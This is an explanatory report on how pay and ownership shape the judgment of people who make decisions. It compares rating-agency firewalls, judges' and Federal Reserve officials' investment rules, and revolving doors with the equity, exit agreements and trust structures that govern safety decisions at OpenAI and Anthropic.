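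The staff look at a sample of ratings, so these cases don't show how common breaches are. The dismissal shows the value of a simple rule. The agency could act at once because share ownership is a matter of record. It is much harder to establish whether sales considerations influenced a rating.

### Whether ratings became more accurate

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after Congress passed the law. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards, but the ratings were not more accurate. There were more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades gave investors less information.

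The paper's explanation is that the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency that fears blame for a default more than losing a client has a reason to give every issuer a slightly lower rating. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

These findings are weak evidence about the firewall. The data end before the SEC adopted its detailed rules in 2014, and Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue rating agencies, which could explain their caution. The worst ratings inflation had also occurred outside corporate bonds. The findings do show that lower ratings are not necessarily better, so a fall in ratings would not by itself show that the firewall had worked.

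### Agencies that still need their clients

Neither set of rules changes who pays for ratings. A large agency can lose any single issuer without much harm, but not a whole class of issuers. The 10 per cent limit does not address this because it applies to each issuer separately. If twenty banks each bring an agency 4 per cent of its revenue, all are well under the limit, yet all may prefer the same lenient method.

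The client concentration limit matters more to small agencies. In November 2025 a client asked Egan-Jones, a small American agency, for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). Egan-Jones applied for a temporary exemption, and the SEC (2026) refused it in March 2026, although it had earlier granted one to a larger agency, KBRA. The SEC had already penalised Egan-Jones in 2022. Investment Executive's *SEC sanctions rating agency for conflicts* reported that Egan-Jones's founder, Sean Egan, had taken part in marketing to a client while helping to determine the client's rating. In a small firm the same few people may find the clients and rate them, which makes any firewall hard to maintain.

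Charging investors instead of issuers does not necessarily help. An investor that already holds a bond gains if the rating rises, and one about to buy may prefer a low rating and a higher yield. Insurers have a particular reason to want high ratings, because regulators let them hold less capital against highly rated investments. Insurers increasingly use private ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer or to selected investors. SEC staff think the pressure to please clients is stronger for these ratings, because outsiders can't compare them with anything.

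A study reported in The Royal Gazette (*Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, 2026) found that ratings systematically understated risk in the $1.8tn private credit market, where funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies. Small and medium-sized agencies issue most of the private ratings that American insurers use.

A more radical reform would have an independent body, rather than the issuer, choose the rating agency. Issuers would still pay, but an agency could not win more business by being lenient. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study such a system for structured products. The SEC reported to Congress in December 2012, and no such system has followed.

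### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks had faced the same conflict a decade earlier. Their analysts published advice on which shares to buy, while their bankers earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, banks published favourable research to win business from these companies. In 2003 and 2004, twelve banks and two individuals reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the SEC and other regulators. Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, puts the total at $875m.

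The banks had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, who could no longer influence analysts' pay. A chaperone had to be present when the two groups communicated. The banks also had to fund independent research (Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A bank could still pay for research from other income, such as trading commissions, but a rating agency that gave up issuers' fees would lose most of its income.

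In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues studied the effect of the settlement and related rules. After these changes, analysts were no longer more likely to recommend a company's shares if their bank did business with it. They were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations about such companies, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. Ratings after Dodd-Frank also became less optimistic without becoming more informative.

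The settlement's remaining restrictions have now ended. The SEC agreed to end them in December 2025 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court approved the change. SEC commissioner Uyeda wrote in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that the requirements were outdated and costly. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, objected in the Wall Street Journal, mainly to the loss of the chaperones.

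The pay firewall remains in Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. The 2015 rule forbids firms to base analysts' pay on their contribution to investment banking, and forbids bankers to supervise analysts, review their draft research or influence their pay. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, notes in *Time to Move On* that the rule covers more than 250 firms that were never part of the settlement.

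Cook also answers Levitt with a case from 2014, in which analysts at several banks improperly sought a role for their employers in a planned share sale. Only some of those banks were bound by the settlement, but the chaperones there had not prevented the conduct. The case shows that the extra restrictions could fail, but not how much other misconduct they deterred.

Rule 2241 may also change. Cook describes FINRA's research rules as open to revision, and FINRA (2026) has since held a roundtable on them with its member firms.

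## Fixed salaries, tenure and trading bans for judges, regulators and central bankers

A rating agency depends on fees from its clients, so a pay firewall can only keep those fees out of an individual analyst's bonus. Governments can go further with judges, regulators and central bankers, because taxpayers pay these officials regardless of what they decide.

Officials are financially disinterested if their own money does not depend on which way they decide, and independent if people who dislike a decision can't punish them for it. A judge with a job for life who owns shares in a company on trial is independent but not disinterested. A bank supervisor who owns no shares, but whom a minister can dismiss next week, is disinterested but not independent, and the same may be true of trustees who oversee an AI company without holding equity in it. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since losing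 a job costs money too, but limits on assets and on pay for results protect disinterest, while secure tenure protects independence.

### From fees to salaries

American officials once earned much of their income from the people and cases they dealt with. Prosecutors collected a fee for each defendant they convicted, and some counties hired "tax ferrets", who kept a percentage of the unpaid tax they tracked down. Parrillo's *Against the profit motive* (2013) traces how legislatures replaced such payments with salaries between 1780 and 1940.

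In *Against the Profit Motive*, Nicholas Parrillo distinguishes fees for services from bounties. When immigrants paid officials a fee to become citizens, the officials had a reason to say yes, much like a loan officer on a volume bonus. Legislatures turned to salaries when they wanted officials who would refuse unqualified applicants. Bounties for enforcement gave officials a reason to punish too often. People came to see enforcement as a hunt for money and trusted the law less, which made them less willing to obey it voluntarily.

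Adam Smith defended court fees, arguing that English courts worked fast and well because they competed for them, each trying "to draw to itself as many causes as it could" (quoted in Boston Review). But the plaintiff chose the court, so a court that wanted more business had a reason to favour plaintiffs, just as a rating agency has a reason to please issuers.

### Judges who profited from convictions

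In the 1920s the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried people without a jury for breaking the state's alcohol ban. He collected his costs from defendants he convicted and received nothing for acquittals. He fined a man named Tumey $100 and earned $12 from the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) overturned the conviction because a judge with a "direct, personal, substantial" financial interest in convicting a defendant denies that defendant due process. The mayor earned about $100 a month from these fees, which the court did not consider trivial. Tumey did not have to prove that the money had swayed the mayor, only that it might tempt an average person in the same position.

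The U.S. Supreme Court also objected that the mayor ran the village's finances, which received part of the fines, so he would have had a reason to convict even without his own $12. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the court found the mayor of Xenia's connection to the money too remote to presume bias, because he had little control over the city's finances and earned the same fixed salary whether he convicted or acquitted, even though fines helped to pay for it.

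*Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) concerned a driver convicted by a mayor who gained nothing personally from the fines but was responsible for his village's budget. Fines and fees from the mayor's court had supplied 37 to 50 per cent of the village's revenue in the previous five years, according to LexPlug's *Ward v. Village of Monroeville*. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this made the trial unfair. It also ruled that the chance of a new trial elsewhere did not remedy the unfairness, because people are entitled to an impartial judge the first time.

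*Ward* shows that a judge on a fixed salary can still lean towards the verdict that keeps the institution solvent.

### Tenure and protected pay

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. It also forbids Congress to cut their pay while they serve. Alexander Hamilton explained why in *Federalist* 79 (1788): "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Congress can still withhold pay rises and let inflation reduce a salary's value.

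Few other officials have as much job security. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve terms of up to 14 years, and the law allows the president to remove them only "for cause". Ordinary staff at regulators have the usual civil service protections. These rules don't restrict what officials own, so lawmakers have had to regulate their investments separately.

### What officials may own

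| Officials | Shares in a company their work affects | Main limits on trading |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | Allowed, but the judge must step aside from the company's cases | None, but they must report trades |
| Executive branch staff | Allowed, but above $15,000 they must usually stay out of cases involving the company | No general limit |
| SEC staff | Banned for firms the SEC directly regulates, such as stockbrokers | Advance clearance, six-month minimum holding |
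| Federal Reserve policymakers | Purchases of any single company's shares banned | 45 days' notice, one-year minimum holding, blackout periods |

The rule for judges is the strictest on small holdings. Since 1974, judges have had to step aside (recuse) from any case in which they, their spouse or a minor child has a financial interest in a party, "however small", according to ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*. If a judge owns $1,000 of shares in a company worth $100bn and the company loses a $1bn claim, the judge loses about $10. That is too little to tempt anyone, but the judge must still recuse. Because nobody has to decide how much money is too much, a clerk can apply the rule by comparing a list of the family's holdings with a list of the parties.

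Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which the official is negotiating a job. A wilful breach is punishable by up to five years in prison. Ethics regulations exempt small holdings and diversified funds.

SEC staff also need clearance before they trade, and they may not sell shares short or buy them with borrowed money. *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (Rajgopal and White, 2014) found that shares tended to fall after staff sold them, including when staff sold before the SEC took action against the company. An investor who bought what staff bought and bet against what they sold would have beaten the market by about 4 per cent a year. The SEC replied that staff sometimes had to sell shares before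 they could work on a case. If so, the conflict rule itself led staff to sell when an insider trader would. A ban on owning shares in individual companies would avoid this problem.

### Federal judges and the duty to step aside

Compliance with the judges' rule has been poor. *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Grimaldi, Jones and Palazzolo, 2021), compared judges' financial disclosures with their caseloads and found that between 2010 and 2018, 131 judges had failed to step aside from 685 lawsuits involving companies in which they or their families held shares. About a fifth of the district judges who had disclosed individual shares had heard at least one such case, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases*.

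The Hill also reports that about two-thirds of the rulings in these cases favoured the judge's financial interests. This is weak evidence that the shares influenced the judges, because large companies with good lawyers may win most contested rulings anyway, and the Journal's figure does not show how judges without shares would have ruled in similar cases. Most of the holdings were probably too small for a ruling to matter much to the judge.

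The judges' excuses suggest carelessness more than greed. ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?* reports that some blamed faulty procedures, some did not know that a spouse's shares counted, and others wrongly believed that shares in an account run by a money manager were exempt. Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system* notes that the courts had introduced software to detect conflicts after a similar newspaper investigation in 2006, but the software can only flag shares that a judge has entered. After The Wall Street Journal contacted the judges, 56 of them told their clerks to notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, which could lead new judges to reopen old rulings.

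Congress responded in May 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act. Judges must now report securities trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, and the courts must publish judges' disclosures in a searchable online database, where litigants can check for conflicts themselves. The Act does not stop judges from owning shares, so the system still depends on someone noticing a conflict. Patrice (2021) criticised the judges' code of conduct for allowing them to own shares but not to hand control to a blind trust, whose owner doesn't know what it holds. The code rules out blind trusts because a judge who doesn't know what they own can't know when to step aside. Judges who hold only diversified funds avoid almost all of these conflicts.

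### Trading at the Federal Reserve

Central bankers cannot avoid conflicts of interest by recusing themselves from particular cases, because an interest rate decision affects the price of nearly everything. In 2021 journalists reported on trades that three senior Federal Reserve officials had made in 2020, while the Fed was intervening heavily to support the economy. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had traded individual shares in amounts above $1m. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed had traded property funds while warning publicly about commercial property. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, had moved at least $1m from a bond fund into share funds the day before the Fed signalled that it might act. All three resigned. The Fed's inspector general later found no breach of the rules then in force, though he criticised how Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades looked.

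The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), reaffirmed in January 2026, is much stricter. It covers the Fed's governors, the presidents of its regional banks and senior staff who advise on interest rates, as well as their spouses and minor children. They may not buy shares in individual companies or funds that concentrate on one industry. They may not own individual bonds, Treasury bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies as investments. They may not sell short, use derivatives or borrow to invest, and they must generally hold any security for at least a year. A spouse may keep shares received from an employer, and officials may keep shares in individual companies they already owned, unless another rule requires a sale.

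The restrictions on timing are designed to make inside knowledge useless. Officials may not trade during the blackout around each interest rate meeting, which runs from the second Saturday before the meeting until the day after it ends, or during a period of market stress declared by the Fed. They must also announce each trade at least 45 days in advance, cannot withdraw the notice, and may not give notice during a blackout. Meetings are usually six or seven weeks apart, which leaves four or five weeks between blackouts, so an official who gives notice in one gap must wait until a later one to trade. At least one meeting takes place in between, and by then most of what the official knew when giving notice is public.

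Policymakers still have some financial interest in their decisions under these rules. They may own broad share funds, and Bernanke and Kuttner (2005) found in *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* that an unexpected quarter-point cut in interest rates raises share prices by about 1 per cent. An official with $2m in such a fund would gain about $20,000 from that cut. Even an official whose only investment is a house would gain from lower rates, so the rules aim to remove unusual stakes and the chance to trade on confidential information.

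Officials have broken the trading rules both before and since the change. Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, violated them between 2017 and 2021, and in November 2025 he announced that he would retire in February 2026 (Inman, 2025). Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, disclosed more than a dozen trades in single companies' shares in 2024, including Apple and Caterpillar (Fortune, 2025). Several of the trades were in blackout periods. She said her spouse had made some of them without her knowledge. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-Fed Governor Kugler Resigned After Violating Trading Rules* (2025), she asked for a waiver in July 2025, and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, refused it. She missed that month's interest rate meeting and announced her resignation days later.

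The Kugler case counts partly in the rules' favour, since disclosure exposed the trades and the chair would not excuse a colleague. But Kugler did not leave until about a year after she first disclosed forbidden trades. Her exit let President Trump, who had been pressing the Fed for lower rates, appoint one of his economic advisers, Stephen Miran, to her seat. Strict rules about money can therefore give politicians a chance to weaken independence. The same month, Trump tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgage applications, which she denied. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants stronger ethics rules, responded to this kind of worry in the Kugler case by saying "Independence does not mean impunity", KRDO reported.

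In September 2026 the inspector general found that the regional banks did not consistently check the shareholdings of candidates for director (Campbell, 2026, *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials*). In November Raw Story's *Trump-picked Fed official faces probe over private dinner with finance executives* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inspector general was examining whether Michelle Bowman, a governor, had broken the rules on speaking to outsiders before a meeting. That case concerns information rather than her own investments, but people who hear a private briefing can profit from it.

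Rules can also be looser for senior officials than for their staff. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, received €140,000 for sitting on the board of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. ECB staff may not accept such payments, and some complained, according to The Irish Times' *‘Double standards’ row as Lagarde receives €140,000 from BIS* (2026). The ECB replied that her role carries governance responsibilities and legal risks that theirs do not.

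### Paying central bankers by results

Some economists have argued that central bankers should have a personal stake in the results of their decisions. Central bankers are tempted to let inflation rise a little to create jobs. Workers and companies expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises without creating the extra jobs. In the 1990s Carl Walsh, and separately Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, proposed to solve this by reducing central bankers' rewards when inflation rises.

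Suppose a central banker weighs inflation against output in the same way as the public and tries to keep output above its sustainable level. If people correctly anticipate this, average inflation will be

π = π* + λ(x* − θ) − t,

where π* is the best rate of inflation, λ the weight on output, x* the output the banker aims for, θ the sustainable level and t the penalty for each extra point of inflation. With π* at 2 per cent, λ at 0.25 and a target for output 4 per cent above the sustainable level, inflation averages 3 per cent if there is no penalty. Setting t at 1 brings it back to 2 per cent.

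Each extra point of inflation reduces the banker's pay by the same amount, so the penalty lowers average inflation without changing the response to shocks. If an energy shortage would cut output by 5 per cent, the banker in this example still lets inflation rise by one point to limit the fall. That is the right decision, but it lowers the banker's pay, and only a high enough fixed salary makes up for such years.

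Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, acknowledged that the penalty for inflation might have to be large, that it could be hard to put into practice, and that the simple version works only if the banker shares the public's priorities. A banker who cared only about inflation would already fight it too hard, and the penalty would make this worse. After the 2008 crisis, many central banks cut interest rates to about zero and wanted inflation to rise. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, find that when such conditions are likely enough, the best contract rewards inflation instead of penalising it, so a pay formula from the 1990s could have pushed policy the wrong way.

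New Zealand came closest to tying a central banker's pay to inflation. Its 1989 law made the governor personally responsible for meeting an inflation target agreed with the government, and allowed the government to dismiss a governor whose performance was inadequate. Donald Brash, the governor at the time, said in an interview (Levy, 1999, *Interview with Donald Brash*) that officials had also considered linking his pay to inflation. The deciding argument against it was that unemployment tends to rise while inflation is falling, so the governor would have earned more as other people lost their jobs.

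New Zealand's inflation reached 2.2 per cent in the year to June 1995, above the 2 per cent ceiling, and exceeded the ceiling again in 1996. Each time, the finance minister publicly asked the central bank's board whether the governor, Don Brash, had performed adequately. The board looked at how he had made his decisions as well as the result, and he kept his job. A new agreement then raised the ceiling to 3 per cent. Walsh had argued in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (1995) that a government able to renegotiate the target has an incentive to set it too high.

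Persson and Tabellini now think reputation probably motivates central bankers much more than money does. They favour targets set by the government, with regular outside reviews. Sweden's parliament has commissioned four such reviews of its central bank, and Norway has had one every year for more than two decades. A critical report from respected economists penalises central bankers but takes account of why they missed the target.

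Some proposals would still tie these officials' pay to results. Bholat, in *Bank of England monetary bosses should have their pay tied to inflation*, suggests cutting British rate-setters' salaries by the amount they miss the target, so that inflation of 10 per cent would cost them 8 per cent of a year's pay. He wants this to give them more authority when they ask workers to accept lower real wages, and doesn't expect it to improve their decisions. He also suggests that a bank supervisor should lose three years of deferred bonuses if the bank fails or needs exceptional support. This would encourage careful supervision, but once a bank was in trouble, the supervisor would have a reason to hide the problem or oppose a rescue that the financial system needed.

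Gersbach and Hahn (2012), in *Inflation Forecast Contracts*, instead propose paying central bankers for accurate forecasts. In their model, this improves welfare overall but has adverse effects on output. Central bankers can make a forecast come true by adjusting interest rates, which someone who only predicts whether a borrower will default cannot do.

### Effort and recruitment

Fixed pay gives officials no financial reason to work hard, and tenure removes the threat of dismissal. The John Locke Foundation makes the point about pay in its review of Parrillo's book, noting that under the old system an official's income depended largely on how hard they worked. Publicity can replace some of the lost pressure. US courts publish the names of federal judges with motions pending for more than six months. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences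 of Judicial Accountability*, found that judges decide many more motions in the week before the list is compiled. This suggests that judges with guaranteed pay still respond to publicity, though deciding more motions before a deadline doesn't necessarily mean deciding them better.

Recruitment is harder when the job pays less than the industry and requires people to sell investments. A 2026 survey by Central Banking put the average salary of a central bank governor at $233,506, far below what senior people earn at large banks. The United States issues certificates of divestiture, which let officials postpone capital gains tax on investments they have to sell if they move the money into diversified funds or government securities. Someone who must sell $2m of shares that cost $500,000 can postpone about $300,000 of federal tax this way, but isn't compensated for any gains the shares make after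 the sale.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses published CVs to follow the careers of US banking regulators. More of them left for private jobs during booms, when banks were taking on risk and experienced supervisors were presumably most useful. The time regulators stayed in their jobs also shortened over the years, especially among the better educated.

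### Later careers in industry

An official on a fixed salary can still hope for a well-paid job with a company they regulate. This need not make them lenient, since employers may want people with a record of toughness and expertise. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on accounting fraud cases. Lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been more aggressive enforcers, although some groups, such as lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of leniency. Lucca and colleagues also found that departures from banking regulators rose when enforcement was intense, which doesn't fit the idea that regulators are lenient in order to get jobs.

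Patent examiners show the opposite pattern. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms they might have wanted to work for. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by citations from later patents. Rating analysts, as described above, also inflated the ratings of their future employers.

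One likely explanation is the type of employer they move to. An SEC lawyer usually joins a law firm, which earns more when enforcement is tough and clients need good defenders. A patent examiner may join the applicant's own law firm, which gains directly from a lenient decision. Public scrutiny may matter too, because a fraud case is public and a judge tests it, while an examiner who grants a weak patent attracts little notice.

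US law deals with this partly through bans and waiting periods. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case they worked on personally. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they were in charge of examining. A longer wait would weaken the temptation further, but it would make the examiner's job less attractive to people who expect to return to industry, and they may know the most about its risks.

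## How people who judge AI risk are paid

Many of the people who judge whether an AI model is dangerous hold much of their wealth in the company that built it, whereas the Federal Reserve bars its policymakers from buying shares in any single company. Safety staff at AI companies receive shares as a normal part of their pay, and founders hold shares worth far more than their salaries. Some of the trustees and directors above them own no shares, but their power to stop a release is limited or little tested.

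### Equity for safety staff

OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5m per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, took the figure from the Wall Street Journal and put it at about six times Google's average when Google went public, adjusted for inflation. The average covers all staff, and a few very large awards to star researchers could raise it well above what a typical safety evaluator receives.

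Safety posts do come with equity, though. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on reducing harm from its models, offering $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

An award can also multiply in value after the company grants it. Fundraising talks reportedly valued Anthropic at $350bn in January 2026. Its IPO in November valued it at $1.5tn, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Shares worth $1m in January would have been worth about $4m by then, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

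Anthropic's leaders seem worried about how such sums affect their staff. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One anonymous candidate wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care mainly about money, but most candidates can guess the preferred answer, and some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

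### What it costs to recommend a pause

Suppose an evaluator has received OpenAI's average award for four years and still holds all of it, worth $6m. The evaluator is about to recommend a pause that would probably cut the share price by 10 per cent. That fall would cost the evaluator $600,000, more than the head of preparedness's annual salary.

A disaster would cost the evaluator money too, so even a selfish evaluator would sometimes recommend the pause. Suppose that a disaster would halve the share price and that a safe release would leave it unchanged. If p is the chance of a disaster, the pause is the cheaper option for the evaluator only if

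p × $3m > $600,000,

which means that p must be above 20 per cent. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, the threshold is 10 per cent. An evaluator who thought only about money would therefore approve a model with a 9 per cent chance of destroying the company, whatever it did to everyone else.

The $600,000 estimate holds only if managers follow the recommendation. If they follow it one time in five, the expected cost falls to $120,000. The evaluator also loses nothing if the price recovers before they sell.

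The share price may not fall at all. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and make the model behave more as people intend. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors might react worse if an evaluator found a finished model unsafe, because that would cast doubt on income they already expected.

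### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He had worked there for four months, and by his account no shares vest until an employee has stayed for six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. An employee in his position could have collected the first shares by staying quiet for two more months. At OpenAI's average rate, six months of awards would be worth $750,000.

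Giving up the money made the warning more credible, since Coxon no longer gained from a high valuation of Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. News that hurt only Anthropic might have raised the value of that equity, but Coxon's warning concerned the whole industry, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. His stake in OpenAI is a weak reason to doubt him, because it would probably have lost value if governments or customers had acted on the warning.

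OpenAI also used to make new employees wait six months for their first shares to vest. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had dropped the wait for new staff so that they could take risks without fearing dismissal before any shares vested. The change also means that a worried new employee gives up less by leaving early. Employees with several years of awards still to vest have more to lose.

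### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees should be able to criticise their company without losing shares that have already vested. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, or if they signed it and later broke it. The promise also barred them from revealing that it existed.

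Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which employees sold their shares. Because the company was private, anyone excluded might have had no other way to sell.

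Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published documents that gave the company similar powers and carried his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from the promise unless the promise was mutual. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

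The threat was powerful even though OpenAI never carried it out. To cancel a bonus, a bank has to show who caused a loss, whereas OpenAI only had to check whether someone had signed. A former employee with $2m of vested equity who saw a one-in-four chance of losing it had an expected loss of $500,000 from refusing to sign. The lending director in the earlier example had an expected loss of only about £3,000 from malus.

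Malus and clawback both give employers power over pay that staff have already earned. If an AI company adopted them with vague triggers, it could use them against a safety researcher who spoke to the press as easily as against an executive who ignored a warning.

### Executives and founders

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an internal group at OpenAI assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Altman owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026 and earned $76,001 there in 2024, Fore reported. On paper, he has less to gain from a rise in OpenAI's value than most of his employees. But Forbes estimated his wealth at $3.1bn, partly from investments in other companies, including Reddit, which licenses its content to OpenAI. He also has a chief executive's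 usual reasons to want the company to grow.

Anthropic's founders have a large direct stake in the company. Dario Amodei received $18m for 2025, mostly in stock and options, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received $16.4m. The board has also promised both of them more share units this year, some conditional on their staying and some tied to the company's stock market listing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, the units tied to the listing gave them a reason to avoid any safety decision that might delay it.

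These sums are tiny beside what the founders already own. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million shares. At the initial price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), each holding was worth about $20bn. A 0.1% rise in the share price is worth $20m to a co-founder, more than either Amodei earned in 2025. Deferring or reclaiming their yearly pay would therefore hardly change their incentives.

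### What the founders' pledge changes

Anthropic's seven co-founders all promised in January 2026 to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). They repeated the commitment for their Anthropic shares in the company's prospectus for investors. The table shows what a 10 per cent fall in the share price from $83 would cost.

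| | Holding | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founder without a pledge | $19.9bn | $2.0bn |
| Co-founder's share after the pledge | $4.0bn | $0.4bn |
| Charities' share after the pledge | $15.9bn | $1.6bn |

The pledge cuts a founder's personal loss by four-fifths. Like any cut in the size of a holding, though, it doesn't change the odds at which a release becomes profitable for the founder.

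The pledge may weaken the incentive by much less than four-fifths. Someone with $20bn can already buy almost anything, so a fall of $2bn would hardly affect how they live. They might instead regret losing the good the money could do, and the pledge directs most of the money to that purpose. A founder who believes that each extra $1bn would save many lives has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price, and so may find it easier to believe that a profitable release is safe.

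The pledge also depends on the founders keeping their word. According to Fore, critics complain that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar public promise by billionaires, have not yet fulfilled it. If Anthropic's founders gave their shares away now and the charities sold them, neither would gain from a higher price later. If the founders or the charities keep the shares for years, the charities' budgets will rise and fall with Anthropic's value. Anthropic employees have also committed to donating shares, with the company matching their gifts. If any of that money reached groups that assess AI companies, those groups would have a stake in Anthropic too.

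The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and they would keep that majority even if they gave away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares.

### Anthropic's trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". In October 2026 it had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June. Anthropic has separated voting rights from financial rights by creating five classes of share.

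| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to a share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including on directors the trust does not choose | No |
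| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trustees gain nothing if the share price rises, but their independence is less clear. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and the founders helped select the first group. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms, much shorter than those of Federal Reserve governors.

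Other people can also overrule the trustees. The trust's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a safeguard for shareholders and explains that the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The trust agreement is not public, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Founders and employees hold the company's shares, so they have a large stake in the share price, while the trustees they can overrule have none.

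The trustees also influence decisions about any particular model only indirectly. They can appoint or replace directors, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Anthropic describes its trustees as disinterested, but it does not describe the directors they choose that way.

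### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI gives some of its overseers more direct power over releases. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the models. Since October 2025, those directors have had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and was led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee in 2024.

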